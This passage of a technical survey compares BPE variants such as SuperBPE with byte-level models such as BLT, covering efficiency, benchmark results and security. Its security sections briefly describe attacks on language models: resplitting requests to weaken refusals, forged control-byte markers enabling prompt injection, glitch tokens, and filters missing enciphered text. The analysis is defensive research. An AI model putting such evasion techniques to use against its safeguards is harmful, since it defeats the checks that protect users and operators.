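A filter that counts characters per token would need new thresholds with SuperBPE, which raises the average for ordinary English from about 4.5 bytes per token to as many as 6.6. Enciphered text contains few common phrases, so its average should rise much less. The wider gap might make disguised text easier to spot, but unusual harmless text, such as a list of names, would also fall further below the average, so false alarms could increase. Filters that search for one word's token number would miss the word inside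 a phrase token, so they should search the text instead.

### How byte models group their input

Removing the merged vocabulary used to make training require much more computation. In *SpaceByte*, Slagle found that a plain byte-level model could need about ten times as much training computation as a subword model to predict text equally well. Slagle's design closed most of the gap by using the largest part of the model mainly at the start of each word, where the next letter is hardest to predict.

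*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule about spaces with a measure of predictability. Its model, BLT, uses this measure to group bytes into patches of varying length.

1. A small language model reads the text and estimates the probability p(v) of each possible value v for the next byte.
2. From these, the program calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which is high when the next byte is hard to predict.
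3. It starts a new patch wherever H exceeds a threshold or, in another version, wherever H rises sharply from one byte to the next.
4. A small encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers.
5. A large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder writes the output one byte at a time.

The entropy is 4 bits if 16 values are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one value has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. The start of a word is usually harder to predict than its ending, so it tends to begin a new patch, and a predictable ending stays in the same patch. The large transformer runs once per patch, so longer patches save computation.

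With 8 billion parameters and the same training computation, the best version of BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tasks, compared with 60.0% for a model with Llama 3's design and tokeniser. This version of BLT used patches about as long as Llama 3's tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues report that longer patches can reduce the computation needed to run the model by up to 50%, but a version with patches of about six bytes averaged 58.0%.

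BLT's advantage was larger on altered text. On a common-sense test altered with changes such as random capitals and missing letters, it scored 64.3% and the Llama 3 model 56.9%. However, Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16 times as much text as that model, also scored 64.3%, so more training data helped with noisy text as much as reading bytes did. This was not true of spelling. BLT scored 99.9% on two spelling tasks and about twice as high as the Llama 3 model on CUTE as a whole.

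### The 2026 comparisons

Later results are consistent on spelling but mixed on general quality. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters without patches. These scored above 99% on CUTE at every size, while the subword models scored between 70% and 81%. The byte models also predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

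In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One read fixed patches of four bytes and the other used BPE. The BPE model predicted text 5.2% better. After equal fine-tuning, the byte model scored 53.7% on a test of manipulating characters, compared with 40.0% for the BPE model, but 7.0% on a test of factual recall, compared with 16.5%. They trained each model only once, and fixed patches are a weaker design than BLT's, so this does not overturn the result at 8 billion parameters.

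Both studies measure prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode each byte of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure is not neutral. An untrained model that gives all V tokens equal probability scores

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

An untrained byte model that gives every token equal probability scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. An equally untrained model with 200,000 tokens averaging 4.45 bytes each scores 17.6/4.45, or about 4.0. SuperBPE's tokeniser had an advantage of 0.88 over BPE's in the same kind of test. Among trained models with different tokenisers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks. Results on actual tasks are therefore a better guide than the 5.2% gap.

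### Security without a vocabulary

A byte model has no alternative splits to exploit, because each text has exactly one byte sequence in UTF-8. An attacker can't weaken a refusal by splitting a request differently, a contractor can't train the model to waste tokens the way FragToken does, and a customer can check a bill by counting bytes. A byte model also has no merge list from which to estimate the training data.

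The small language model sets BLT's patch boundaries, and someone who controls that part of the software could move them. Pagnoni and colleagues changed the threshold after training and the scores improved, so BLT tolerates at least some other boundaries. Outsiders who send only text can't set the boundaries directly, but they can write text that is hard to predict, which shortens the patches and makes the large transformer run more often. An operator would therefore still need to limit computation.

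Glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" also disappear, because no long string has its own embedding that training might have missed. A byte model can still handle rare words badly, because its training data contains few examples of them. BLT also adds embeddings for runs of three to eight bytes, and unrelated runs can share an embedding. A rare run might therefore pick up misleading information from a common one, which could bring back a mild form of the glitch-token problem.

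Chat models that read bytes still need markers to separate instructions from untrusted text. Maliyawala and Lisal separate documents in their training data with the byte 1E, a control character that is also valid in ordinary text. If a chat model used such a byte as a marker, an outsider could forge the marker by including that character in a message. A safer design would reserve numbers above 255 for markers, or use some of the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 and reject any input that contains them. Neither design would make the model obey the markers, so prompt injection would still be possible. Look-alike letters would also remain a problem.

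Byte models can also still produce invalid output, because the proof by Firestone and colleagues applies to them too. Moon and colleagues tested how well ten open models with ordinary subword vocabularies completed rare characters from their first bytes, counting an unfinished character as a failure. The output was fully valid 89.8% of the time for Qwen 3.5 9B, 49.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

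Given only the first byte of a four-byte character, their own small model produced the same emoji all 43 times, because that was the only four-byte character in its training text. Software can guarantee valid UTF-8 by blocking any byte that would break its rules, but it can't make the model choose the right character. When a sentence and the first bytes both pointed to a particular character, the model completed that character correctly only 60.3% of the time.

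Models with small vocabularies, which spell out more characters in bytes during training, were generally better at choosing the right one. Byte models spell out every character this way, so they should make fewer such mistakes than the models in the test, though Moon and colleagues did not test BLT.

### Why deployed models still use BPE

The main obstacle is speed, because BLT's decoder writes one byte at each step while a subword model writes several. Even a small decoder must load its weights from memory at every step, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of steps in several ways. In one, the decoder drafts several bytes beyond the end of a patch, and the full model checks them together and keeps those before the first mistake. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic by up to 77% with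 no loss of quality. A faster method fills in whole blocks of bytes in parallel and cuts it by up to 92%, but the answers get worse.

These estimates come from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and compare the new methods with the original BLT, not with a subword model. Drafting could leak information through timing, as it does in subword models.

Another reason, Pagnoni and colleagues point out, is that developers have optimised the standard libraries for models with tokenisers, so BLT may run more slowly than its operation count suggests. SuperBPE is much easier to adopt, at least for a new model, because it needs no changes to the model's design or the software that runs it, and its tokeniser takes a few hours to train on 100 processors.

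Changing the vocabulary of a finished model is harder, because its embeddings were learned for the old tokens. Rana and colleagues replaced the tokeniser of Llama 3.2 1B with their own. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their embeddings, and each new token started with the average embedding of the old tokens that made it up. They then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer on another 40 billion tokens. The average score stayed at 34% on English tests and fell from 58% to 57% on Indian-language tests, although the MMLU score fell from 32% to 29%. The replacement mostly worked, but a much larger model would cost far more to retrain, and its developer would have to repeat the safety tests.

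### The alternatives compared

None of these changes prevents prompt injection or stops a program from turning untrusted text into control tokens. The table compares their effects on the other weaknesses.

| Change | Removes or reduces | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that keep characters whole | Most tokens that mix whole and partial characters | Alternative splits, under-trained tokens, invalid output | Slightly slower tokeniser training |
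| SCRIPT-BPE with whole-character merges | All mixed tokens, and the longer starting sequences of non-Latin scripts | Alternative splits, under-trained tokens | Possible mismatches between a character's two starting tokens |
| Deleting intermediate tokens | Leftovers from merging | Alternative splits, strings from one repetitive source | A slower, non-standard encoding procedure |
| Source-aware training | Most under-trained tokens in small code models | Alternative splits, some word fragments | A need to record where each text came from |
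| SuperBPE and BoundlessBPE | Computation per text, and probably some under-trained tokens | Alternative splits, invalid output | English prompts that end inside a token, and new thresholds for filters |
| Byte models such as BLT | Alternative splits, glitch tokens in the vocabulary, most spelling errors | Invalid output, look-alike letters | Slower generation, and in BLT higher costs for unpredictable text |
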